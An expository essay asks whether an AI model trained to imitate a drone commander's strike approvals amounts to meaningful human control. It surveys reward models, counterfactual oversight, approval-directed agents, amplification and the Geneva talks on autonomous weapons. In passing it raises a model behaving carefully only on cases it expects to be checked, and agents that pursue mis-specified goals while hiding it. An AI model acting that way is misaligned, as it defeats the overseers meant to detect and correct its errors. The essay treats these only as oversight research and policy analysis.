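# Does oversight by a model of a human count as meaningful human control?

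## Meaningful human control and the models that stand in for an overseer

Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans govern a system's important decisions in a way that makes them properly responsible for them. Campaigners and diplomats first demanded it for autonomous weapons, and people now demand it for self-driving cars, surgical robots and AI in general. They assume that the overseer is a person, but engineers can also build an AI system that approves decisions by imitating a person who used to approve them. People disagree about whether this still counts as human control, and the answer depends largely on why they wanted a human overseer.

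A hypothetical commander leads a unit that flies armed drones. Software finds possible targets, and for two years no drone fired until she had looked at the video and the intelligence summary and approved the strike. She refused fairly often. A log recorded every case and her decision. Engineers then trained a model on the log, and the model now gives the yes or no in a fraction of a second while she does other work.

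When a model stands in for the officer, a drone still cannot fire without an approval, and the approvals still follow her pattern. If she turned down strikes near a school on weekday mornings, a good model turns them down too. But she no longer considers each case herself. She does not see tonight's truck, so she cannot notice something about it that no earlier truck had, or change her mind. The log records her answers but very little of her reasoning. If the truck turns out to have carried farm workers, the officer who would once have had to explain the approval never looked at it.

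An overseer is a person or system that approves, rejects, scores or stops another system's actions. The model in this example is a modelled overseer, an AI system that oversees by predicting or imitating human judgement. The commander is its source person, the human whose judgement it imitates. Fidelity is how closely the model's answers match the ones she would have given.

The example is invented, but in March 2022 the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a similar programme named In the Moment. DARPA (2022) started from the observation that combat and medical triage often present choices with no single right answer, so two seasoned leaders may handle the same situation differently. Without right answers to check against, an error rate cannot show whether an algorithm deserves trust, and the obvious substitute is its resemblance to somebody trusted. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s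 In the Moment (ITM) Program*, described triage algorithms meant to match trusted humans in attributes such as risk tolerance and rule following, with a numerical score for the match. The programme's evaluators want to know whether a better match makes people more willing to delegate a hard decision. Kitware, a contractor, describes the aim more mildly in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), as support for human decision-makers, and reports that a second phase extends the work to cybersecurity. These algorithms choose which patient to treat, while the commander's model approves what another machine has chosen, but both rely on likeness to a person as the basis for trust.

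### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the human's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human intervention. Human Rights Watch defined these terms in 2012, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still quotes the in-the-loop definition in arguing for meaningful human control at the US Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch also warned, in a point that still applies, that supervision can be so limited that an on-the-loop weapon is effectively out of the loop.

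Weapons have probably already killed people with humans out of the loop. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes ten drones that flew into a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers, using AI to identify targets. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice about *New Scientist*'s report, calls the episode a test.

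Even in that case, a person chose the field and launched the swarm. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects to "in the loop" language for roughly this reason, since it suggests that a human continuously watches each engagement, which is not true of existing conventional weapons either. The commentary would instead emphasise the judgement a human exercises in authorising force before anyone deploys the weapon. This helps the case for a modelled overseer, because the commander also exercised her judgement beforehand.

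Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test based on what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision is made, the human is a gate and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead but the human could have stopped or altered it, the human is a switch and is on the loop. A commander might see nearly identical screens for a drone that fires only if she approves and one that fires unless she objects within ten seconds, but if she does nothing, only the second drone fires.

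By this test the commander was a gate, and a model now fills that role. Her current position depends on details the example has not yet given. She is on the loop if she can watch the approvals come through and cancel one before the drone fires. Baum and Laux also count a human who reads the log every Friday and orders changes, although these corrections come too late to save anyone killed in that week's strikes. They allow for a human who sets the limits in advance, too. A commander who only supplies the training data might seem to fit this description, because her past approvals determine what the model will permit.

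But Baum and Laux require that the human be able to inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits accordingly; a choice that nobody can revisit is merely design. So a commander keeps a kind of involvement if she can examine the model's approvals and have it retrained, but not if she left her log behind and moved to another post, however closely the model matches her decisions.

A human gate may still do the job badly. Someone who approves every request without judging any of them is in the loop, but Baum and Laux deny that such a person is overseeing anything. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. A fair comparison is therefore between the model and the commander as she actually works, including when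 she faces a queue of requests at the end of a long night.

### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for operational measures, taken before or during a system's use, that prevent failures. They use "oversight" mostly to mean detecting failures, getting them corrected and giving people reasons to avoid future ones. Other writers draw the line elsewhere (Gaube and colleagues count a radiologist who corrects an AI report before it does any harm as performing oversight), but the distinction is worth keeping because a modelled overseer does not fit neatly into either category.

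Manheim and Homewood class training on human feedback as control set in advance, since it shapes a model's outputs before anyone uses it. They also describe a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can treat this as a machine overseen by an inspector, or as a single system that includes a human. The same choice arises with the drones. If the system is only the drones, the approving model looks like an overseer inspecting another system's work, but if the system includes the model, it is one automated weapon with an internal filter and no human. What happens in the field is the same under both descriptions, so an army's claim that every strike undergoes independent review may depend entirely on where it draws the system's boundary.

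Manheim and Homewood would make organisations write down which method addresses which risk and argue that the method is enough. Gaube and colleagues go further on one point, because their definition of human oversight requires one or more people to monitor the system and intervene, though technology may help them. On that definition, the model alone cannot supply human oversight, but it could be a tool for somebody who does. The commander might move from judging single strikes to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which here would mean auditing the model's record and ordering retraining.

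That promotion changes what she is judging. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) examines agents built on large language models that would merge battlefield intelligence, and finds it hard to imagine any workable oversight of them that does not rely on AI. Davidovic leaves open whether it is enough for humans to oversee agents that oversee other agents. But the humans at the top would be assessing evidence that the overseeing agents perform as expected, instead of assessing targets. A commander may be very good at telling a weapons crew from a farming family and have no particular skill at telling a sound model from one that has drifted. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs, and her experience does not guarantee that she can detect a model's failures.

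### What the human is there to secure

People insist on a human overseer for different reasons. Davidovic names safety, the attribution of responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. For the commander's case, these purposes can be stated as fewer errors, someone answerable, respect for those affected, and legitimate authority, meaning that the decision came from a person or body with the right to make it. Because a single competent officer can serve all four at once, it is easy to miss that they are separate.

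Human control can fail to prevent an error and still work as intended in giving someone responsibility for it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes such a case from August 2009, when Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon on a ridge in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts put the enemy close by, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

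Ramos grants that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting the machine decide, at least in close ground combat. A modelled overseer would have been a poor remedy, because all of Ramos's inputs pointed the same way and a model trained faithfully on decisions like his would presumably have approved the shot too. Training a model to match a person's decisions is different from training it to make correct ones. A model of a careful commander may avoid the mistakes she makes when tired, if her log contains few of them, but it will reproduce the mistakes she makes consistently.

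Answerability is harder to copy than a pattern of approvals. The commander could sign a statement accepting every approval the model gives as her own, but that wouldn't settle whether it would be fair to blame her. Philosophers have developed conditions called tracking and tracing to decide this. Davidovic proposes a less demanding minimum, that human judgement must figure in an ordinary explanation of why the outcome occurred. She gives the example of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld the alibi. The officer's omission explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

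The commander's model partly passes this test. One reason the drone hit the truck is that the commander approves strikes like that one. This explains why strikes of that type go ahead, but it doesn't show whether anyone thought this one should. Davidovic holds that human judgement can be so far removed from an outcome that it no longer serves the purposes people wanted it for. Her pessimism rests largely on agents that set their own sub-goals and reinterpret orders as their memory changes. A model that can only approve or reject strikes has less room to do this, so the commander's judgement is closer to the outcome than that of Davidovic's officers, though still some way removed from it.

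Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that respect for the people under the drone requires a decision to kill them to come from a being able to grasp what it is deciding. "AI computes; it does not judge," Ramos writes, and he means that a system comparing pixels with learned patterns never sees a child or a rifle. If he is right, a more faithful model of the overseer does not meet this requirement. The opposing view, also concerned with the people under the drone, is that civilians on the road would rather have a careful commander's standards applied every time than the attention of an exhausted one.

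The clearest example of a model without legitimate authority is the "virtual commander" at China's National Defence University. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, reported that it imitates human commanders' experience, thought patterns and personality, including their flaws. It holds supreme command in computer war games, but its makers confine it to the laboratory because Chinese rules forbid AI to lead the armed forces and only the Central Military Commission of the Communist Party may mobilise them. The prohibition applies however good the imitation is, since even a perfect copy of a general would not hold the general's commission.

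### Three kinds of modelled overseer

A learned reward model is trained on human comparisons or ratings to give another system's behaviour a numerical score. These judgments usually come from a group of raters, so the model's scores may not match the views of any one of them.

A predictor of approval estimates what a particular person would say about a case, and the system acts on that estimate. The model in the commander's unit is one example. In some designs, the real person still answers a few randomly chosen cases.

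An emulation is a proposed computer reproduction of a particular person's mind, detailed enough to judge as that person would. It would have to deliberate on each new case in something like the way she would, whereas a predictor only has to reach the same answer.

All of these need evidence about the source person, which may be scarce. Davidovic doubts that enough clean, standardised data exists to train a battlefield system on what commanders flagged as important. She is writing about merging sensor feeds, which needs far more than a log of yes-or-no decisions, but the commander's log also has little data on some kinds of case. It will have the least on unusual cases, where the commander's judgement mattered most.

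An AI judge that applies written rules differs from a modelled overseer because it doesn't imitate anyone. If a language model is given the rules of engagement and asked whether a strike complies, the rules determine whether its answer is correct, regardless of what the commander would have decided. A modelled overseer is correct when it decides as the person it models would have. If it approves a strike she would have refused, it has failed at its task, even if the strike was lawful and wise.

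### Two answers

The case for counting the model as human control is that the commander's standards determined what the drones did, and pressing the button was only the means of applying them. One person can study only so many strikes before she starts approving them without scrutiny, while the model can apply her standards to every strike at any hour. On this view, insisting on her personal attention would reduce the influence of her judgement on the outcome.

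The reply is that predicting a judgement is different from making one. Someone who judges a strike considers it while open to reasons that no earlier case contained, then decides and takes responsibility for the decision. The model predicts what that person would have decided. A court clerk who correctly predicts every verdict has still never tried a case, and nobody would send a defendant to prison on the clerk's prediction.

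These answers differ greatly on how much it matters that the model closely matches the commander. If meaningful control means that her standards take effect, the closeness of the match is almost all that matters, and experiments can settle much of the question. But if she has to make the decision herself, even a perfect match would not be enough, because no one would have decided on the strike.

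## Designs that predict what a human overseer would decide

How much of the commander's judgement a model preserves depends on how engineers build it. They can consult her only once, or they can keep sending her questions, though usually about strikes she can no longer stop. Researchers have worked out several designs between these extremes, and developers already use one of them to train most chatbots.

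### Learned reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train language models with learned reward models. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the reward model as simulating the humans who would otherwise have to supply the rewards.

The engineers first show raters two responses to the same request, a and b, and ask which is better. They then fit a function r that gives every response a score, on the assumption that a rater's choice depends on the gap between the two scores:

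P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater picks a. A one-point lead for a raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Fitting adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The next stage doesn't need the raters. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Engineers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because training too hard for high scores produces responses that the reward model mistakenly rates highly, a failure known as overoptimisation.

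The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The scores therefore indicate which of two strikes the raters would prefer, but not whether they would have allowed either. Somebody would have to choose a cut-off score before a reward model could replace the commander, because the comparisons don't provide one.

The scores don't represent any particular person's judgment either. Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer a and 40% firmly prefer b. The best-fitting scores put a ahead by about 0.4, as they would if every rater were unsure and chose a 60% of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* points out that if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training rewards a model for sounding truthful. An officer who compares two written strike recommendations but can't check the intelligence behind them is in the same position.

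Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers now have language models make many of them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential version in 2022, *Constitutional AI*, in which people still compared responses for helpfulness, but a language model compared them for harmlessness using a short list of written principles. How far this removes the source person depends on what the AI rater does. If engineers trained it to imitate human raters, the new reward model imitates that imitation and learns from its errors. If it applies written principles, it doesn't imitate anyone, and the human contribution is the text of the principles plus whatever sample of the ratings people check.

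In either case, people do their work in batches before release, and perhaps again before the next version, but nobody consults them about any decision the finished system makes.

### Counterfactual oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later helped to develop RLHF, proposed counterfactual oversight in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. Under this arrangement, a system does what it predicts a human would tell it to do if asked, and asks only in rare, randomly chosen cases. Christiano added it as a fourth option to having a human in, on or out of the loop.

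The essay is undated, but Christiano probably wrote it in 2014 or 2015. The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, a reading list on AI safety, dates his closely related essay on approval to 2014. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also gave him a $50,000 grant to study counterfactual oversight, apparently in the round that its *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced in 2015.

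Each time the system needs a verdict, it flips a biased coin, which in Christiano's example comes up heads 0.001% of the time. The system sends the case and its context to a human only if the coin comes up heads, and the human may answer long afterwards. Either way, the system acts on a prediction of what the human would eventually answer if asked.

So even the human who gets the question doesn't decide the case. If the coin toss selects Tuesday's strike, the commander may conclude on Thursday that she would have refused it, and her answer improves the next prediction. She most resembles Baum and Laux's human who reads the log on Friday, except that a coin toss determines what she reads. She is neither a gate nor a switch in their sense.

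The scheme uses a coin because nobody can observe what the overseer would have said about a case she was never asked about. The system instead predicts what she will say if the coin comes up heads. In the few cases where it does, engineers can score the prediction against her answer. This works only if the system can't foresee the flip. Otherwise it could be careful only with the cases that someone will check. Christiano's companion essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, translates the scheme into ordinary machine learning. People label a random subset of the cases that arise in use, chosen after the system has acted, and the system keeps learning from the labels. The training cases then can't differ noticeably from the rest. This deals with distribution shift, the difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it meets in use, which is a serious worry for a model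 trained on a commander's two-year-old log.

Christiano's reasons for favoring this design are mostly about time. A person can oversee far more decisions if she reviews very few of them, and the machine doesn't have to wait for her. She can also think for hours about a case that the machine decided in seconds, so the machine predicts her considered verdict rather than the hurried one a live overseer would give. A review can take long enough for a group to do it instead. Christiano mentions a "democracy-in-the-loop", though he admits to a few practical issues.

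### What ten questions a day can establish

At his example rate of 0.001%, a human reviews about ten decisions a day from a system that makes a million. If 0.1% of the predictions are wrong, the system makes 1,000 errors a day, and the human comes across one about every 100 days, in which time the system makes about 100,000.

Showing that the error rate is low takes longer still. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of n consultations in a row without an error would be 0.999 to the power n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. So an engineer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 error-free consultations, or 300 days at ten a day. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.01%, ten times lower than required, would have about a one in four chance of failing this test by making at least one error.

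The human would see unusual cases least often. A type of decision that comes up ten times a day in that million would reach the human about once in 27 years. The commander's own unit is too small for the scheme, because with 50 requests a day, the coin would pick one every five and a half years.

Christiano's partial answer is that a capable predictor needs few direct observations. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker will object to a plan that involves dropping them. He also notes that many similar machines can share the same data. These points may well solve the problem of learning, but they help less with checking. Even if a predictor learned the commander's standards in a week, her superiors would still need the 300 days to find out whether it had.

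The 0.001% rate was only an example and could be raised. At 1%, the system would send out 10,000 cases a day and collect its 3,000 answers in a little over seven hours. But if each answer took six minutes, the work would occupy 125 people full time, and six minutes is much shorter than the long reflection that made the scheme attractive.

Another way to save the commander's time is to consult the commander when the model is unsure. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) lists detecting ambiguous cases among the open problems whose solution would help machines query humans when necessary. This method misses errors that the model makes confidently. Of the two methods, only random checks would catch those, so a sensible army would use both.

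### What the consulted human knows

A consultation compares the model with a person who has read a file, but somebody at the scene may know more. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated agents that could consider what a human was inclined to do before choosing an action. Agents that took little account of this inclination (a setting of 0.1) did only slightly better than an ordinary learning agent, while those that took a lot of account of it (0.9) did about as well as the best policy available. The paper concludes that agents should keep using human intuition even after they have finished learning, as long as the human has information about the task. These are simulations, but the same reasoning applies to a model of an overseer. If a commander reacts to something in a radio operator's voice, and the voice never enters the record, the model can't predict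 her reaction. Consulting her later won't reveal the gap, because she will be reading the same record.

The commander may also know too much by the time she gives her own answer. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds the requirement that nothing the predictor does may influence the answer it is later scored against, because otherwise a prediction can make itself come true. This requirement is hard to meet with drone strikes. By Thursday the strike has happened, and the commander may have heard that the truck carried farm workers or that the model approved the strike. Engineers would have to show her the case as it stood before the strike and hope she hasn't already heard about it.

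An overseer who gets a question only once in several years may not answer it normally. The LessWrong post *Humans get different counterfactuals* warns that when a design depends on very rare events, people may conclude that something has gone badly wrong and behave strangely. Christiano responds to a similar concern, that the human will forget the job, by having one person cover thousands of machines, so that a few cases arrive every day. That works for a warehouse, but it makes the commander an overseer of units she has never visited.

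Dai and Christiano disagree about what a poor predictor would do. Christiano expects it to miss things that a human would have caught, but not to act on different preferences from the human's. Dai suspects that a rough approximation of a person could be human-like but have values that no human has, and warns that a system might behave very badly while it is still adjusting to new conditions. Dai's worry looks more serious for drones than for warehouse robots, because a drone would carry out real strikes while it learns.

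### Christiano's test, and his claim about weapons

Christiano proposes a test for whether to prefer the model to a live human. It involves recording the circumstances of a set of decisions and having people deliberate about each at length. Their verdicts are the standard for judging both the model and a human who has to decide at normal speed. If the model comes closer to that standard, he says, the objection to automated decisions becomes "substantially weaker".

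For the commander, a panel of officers might spend a day on each of 1,000 old cases. Suppose her decisions at the time match the panel's in 900 cases and the model's match in 930, so the model passes. These totals don't show what kinds of mistakes were made. Her 100 misses may be close calls at the end of a shift, while the model's 70 may include a few strikes that no officer would have approved in any condition.

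Christiano thinks counterfactual oversight would be, for a system that passed, "a legitimate response to the most common concerns" about human rights violations by autonomous weapons, and he adds that passing might already be possible in simple contexts. He is more worried that such weapons make killing cheap and safe for the side that uses them, and accurately predicting a commander's decisions does not address that.

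The claim is reasonable if the concern is unlawful or careless killing, because the test measures how often the decisions depart from careful human judgement. It doesn't answer the objections that someone must be accountable for each death, or that the decision to kill must come from a being that understands it. Christiano argues that, with a strong predictor, one can trace any failure either to the predictor or to a judgement that a human overseer would also have got wrong. This helps investigators find the cause of a failure, but it doesn't settle whom they may blame.

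Christiano's grant summary, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), which went online years after the award, calls counterfactual oversight an "intermediate approach" between meaningful human control and a machine that pursues a goal without oversight. It uses "meaningful human control" for arrangements in which AI only supplies capabilities and advice, so that each decision reflects a human operator's wishes. So Christiano, who invented the scheme, treated it as a substitute for meaningful human control, at least when he applied for the grant, to be used where such control had become too slow and expensive.

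### Agents that choose whatever the overseer would rate highest

So far, the model of the commander has only reviewed what another machine proposes. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an agent that uses the predicted judgement to choose its actions. The agent estimates how a particular overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed drone would compare circling again, asking for a better image, leaving, and firing, then do whichever it expects the commander would rate highest.

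The commander's predicted opinion applies to every step the drone takes, even steps towards a result she wants. A drone given a goal, such as destroying enemy vehicles, would instead find its own means. Relying on predicted approval also limits the agent. A chess program of this kind plays moves that look good to its overseer, so it won't play a brilliant move that the overseer can't appreciate. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects mistakes to be milder. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes lax, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal may work against its owner and hide it.

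The ratings have to show how bad each mistake would be, which a yes or no can't do. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead treats needless caution as a small fault and rates it 0.995, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting rises to about 0.995, so the agent waits. The overseer's view of which action is best is the same in both cases. The agent's behaviour changes because the ratings now reflect how bad each mistake would be, and the commander's log of approvals and refusals does not record that information.

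The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* lists an early example, Knox and Stone's 2009 system TAMER, in which a human supplied rewards and the agent always took the action with the highest predicted reward. Christiano's agent predicts the ratings of a much better-equipped overseer, who might have many assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight, while the real overseer is "relaxing on the beach". This makes the fidelity of the predictions hard to define and even harder to measure. To check a prediction of what a commander would think about one truck after six months with a staff of forty, someone would have to give her the six months and the staff. Christiano recognizes that very long reflection might change a person's priorities in surprising ways, and prefers to predict what she would say after a few hours at her desk.

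The real person decides how often the agent consults them. Christiano recommends that in high-stakes settings the overseer should sometimes give the best rating to "ask me", even when the agent can already predict the answer correctly, so that it also asks when its prediction is confident but wrong. Unlike the coin, this can let a living human review a decision before it takes effect, so the commander would again have to approve some strikes. But the agent has to predict which strikes those are. A model trained on her log would learn approval purely from examples, and Christiano says he wouldn't want to use that version where the stakes are high.

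### Overseers who consult the model

An overseer who is slower and less informed than the system she supervises will approve things that she shouldn't. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano proposes letting her use the system as an assistant. A person who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than herself, and with that agent's help she can oversee one that is slightly smarter still. In practice, the engineers ask the human to rate a random sample of the agent's proposed actions and train a model on her ratings. As the agent improves, its help makes her ratings better, which improves the next round of training data.

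*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives a more exact version called imitative amplification. A human answers a question with help from a model, M, and the pair is called Amp(M). The engineers train M to imitate the pair, which makes M a better assistant and so improves the pair. They then train M to imitate the improved pair, and repeat this many times. With a perfect learner and unlimited data, the process would end in what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of humans, each of whom answers a question by putting smaller questions to others, who do the same.

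When asked about the truck, the modelled commander might delegate three questions: who usually drives this road at night, whether the radio intercept fits this vehicle, and what happens if the drone waits an hour. Each goes to another copy of the modelled commander, which can split it again. After five rounds of splitting into three, a single approval depends on 364 modelled judgements. If each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and any error spoiled the result, about 30% of approvals would be affected. This is a worst case, because a sensible questioner notices answers that don't fit together. Still, high accuracy on single questions does little to guarantee that the final approval is right.

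The design is attractive because humans do all the reasoning in the ideal tree. Hubinger hopes that this would keep the tree safe, but doubts whether it would always be clever enough, since some problems may need a flash of insight that dividing the work can't reproduce. No such tree of people exists, so engineers train a finite model to behave as the tree would. Hubinger notes that the model can even replace the human in Amp(M) some of the time, either at a fixed rate or more often when it is confident, and he considers the resulting procedure effectively the same.

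Hubinger may be right about training, but this is a large concession on human control. The person who was meant to anchor the whole structure is now involved in only a share of the training questions, and someone has to decide how small that share may get. Hubinger also wants a human, helped by an earlier version of the model, to inspect for deception or other dangerous behaviour whenever the training target changes. The living person's most important role in this design may be as an inspector.

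### Values collected in advance

Another design models the commander's values instead of predicting her individual verdicts. An interviewer asks her about hypothetical cases, works out how much weight she gives to each consideration, and passes the weights to an artificial agent, which applies them to cases she never discussed. A predictor of approval fails whenever its output differs from her verdict, but an agent that applies her values might differ because she was tired and misapplied her own standards, in which case it is far from obvious which of them was wrong.

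A commander's answers may not be enough to predict what she would decide in a new case. Suppose the agent scores a strike as its military value minus w times the number of civilian deaths expected, and approves any strike that scores above zero. The commander would approve a strike worth 10 with one expected death, so w is below 10. She would refuse the same strike with three, so w is above 3.3. With two expected deaths, the agent fires if w is 4 and holds back if w is 6, and both values fit her answers. A good interviewer would ask her about two deaths next, but real cases involve dozens of considerations, and some questions will always go unasked.

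Lee and colleagues tried a civilian version in *WeBuildAI* (2019), for a service that carries surplus food to charities. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible deliveries, and each built a model of their own priorities. The system then counted each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go. Participants helped shape the rule and could inspect their own models, but they didn't vote on the deliveries themselves.

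The usual objection to fixing values in advance is that people can't state all of them. The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* imagines a robot that is ordered to keep the living room clean and locks everyone out so that nobody can make a mess. Christiano's example is a rule to buy any asset whose price should be higher tomorrow, which seems sound until the asset is frozen, or the purchase turns out to be illegal or politically explosive. A predicted human could object to such a purchase without having foreseen it, which was one of Christiano's main reasons for predicting verdicts. He also worries that an agent with the wrong goals might never correct them by itself.

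Some researchers therefore propose that the agent remain uncertain about what people value and treat human behaviour as evidence. Such an agent has a reason to be careful and to defer to its operators, because they know something that it doesn't. Taylor and colleagues point out that this protection lasts only as long as the uncertainty. An agent that became confident that people value only the sensation of pleasure might try to give opiates to as many people as possible.

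In the simple version, the commander contributes one set of interviews and perhaps a review when doctrine changes. In the uncertain version, she keeps contributing for as long as the agent learns from her, though she may not know that it is learning from what she does.

### Emulation

An emulation would make the interviews unnecessary, since it would reproduce the mind that answers them. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), still a standard account of what this would take, divides the work into scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a model of how its parts behave, and running the model on a computer. Emulating an overseer would also require checking that the emulation judges as the original person did.

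In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues ran a simplified simulation based on that wiring, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of that sample, and as of late 2026 nobody has scanned a whole one at this resolution.

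More scanning wouldn't be enough to simulate a human brain, because a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how strongly one neuron affects another and how experience changes the connection. Biologists have had the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, and decades later they still had no simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. Faster AI research may reduce the time needed to simulate a human brain, but there is no available evidence of how much. The products that companies sell today as "digital twins" of a person are language models fitted to that person's writings or interviews, so they are predictors.

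If engineers did build a working emulation, the source person would provide all of her input in a single scan and none afterwards, although the emulation might itself count as a person. Current methods for recording individual connections between neurons involve cutting preserved brain tissue into very thin slices. A commander scanned this way would be dead, so she could not review the emulation's decisions or say whether she agreed with them.

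## What states have agreed and refused in the talks on autonomous weapons

An army that wanted to use the commander's model would have to reconcile it with the law of war. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have tried to work out what that law requires of people when a weapon picks its own targets. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding description of such weapons and some non-binding wording about human control, but two months later they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

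### The convention and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, so its members can respond to a new weapon by adding a protocol. It has 128 members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. This keeps the big military powers in the talks but makes the texts vague wherever those powers disagree.

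The members assigned autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Most of these experts are diplomats, military officers and lawyers who speak for their governments, though the Red Cross and campaigners may speak too. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). So the group was drafting an agreement without knowing whether it would be a treaty or a set of recommendations. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he kept revising as governments commented.

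### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 and called for such control over individual attacks. In *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a memorandum for delegates that November, it said that the people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area and must be accountable for the outcome, and that a human must start the attack by a positive action. The commander met these requirements when she approved strikes herself. With the model in her place, no human does anything between the detection of the truck and the shot.

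The US government has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise such judgement. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) cites the version revised on 25 January 2023. US officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement need not involve manual control. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, they argued that the main issue is whether machines help to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Of the official statements described here, this is the most favourable to a modelled overseer, because a faithful model of the commander carries out her intentions, or at least those she had when she filled in the log.

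In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which do not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. "Human-machine interaction" should ensure that a weapon's use is lawful, at whatever stages of its life this requires. Another principle is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. An opponent of the commander's model could cite this principle against anyone who calls the model's output the commander's judgement.

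The rolling text then reintroduced control. By November 2024 it treated human control and judgement as essential to the use and effects of these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The term "context-appropriate" let governments accept less human involvement in a warship's defence against missiles than in a strike on a town.

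That draft was fairly specific about what the phrase involved. States were to ensure an assessment of legal obligations "by a human", limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and be able to deactivate the weapon in time. They were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Counterfactual oversight might have conflicted with this last measure, because the model keeps learning while it is in use. Its defenders could have replied that a human supplies every new label, but they could not have claimed that a human examines what the model learns from it.

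In the group's final week, which began on 31 August 2026, delegates argued about In den Bosch's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because its delegate thought the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. The British delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need, and that the essential thing is to maintain human judgement. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text still made clear that humans exercise the control.

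So the new order matters less than it might seem. It allows machines to serve as controls, possibly including the commander's model, but such a control would still need to be backed by a human's judgement.

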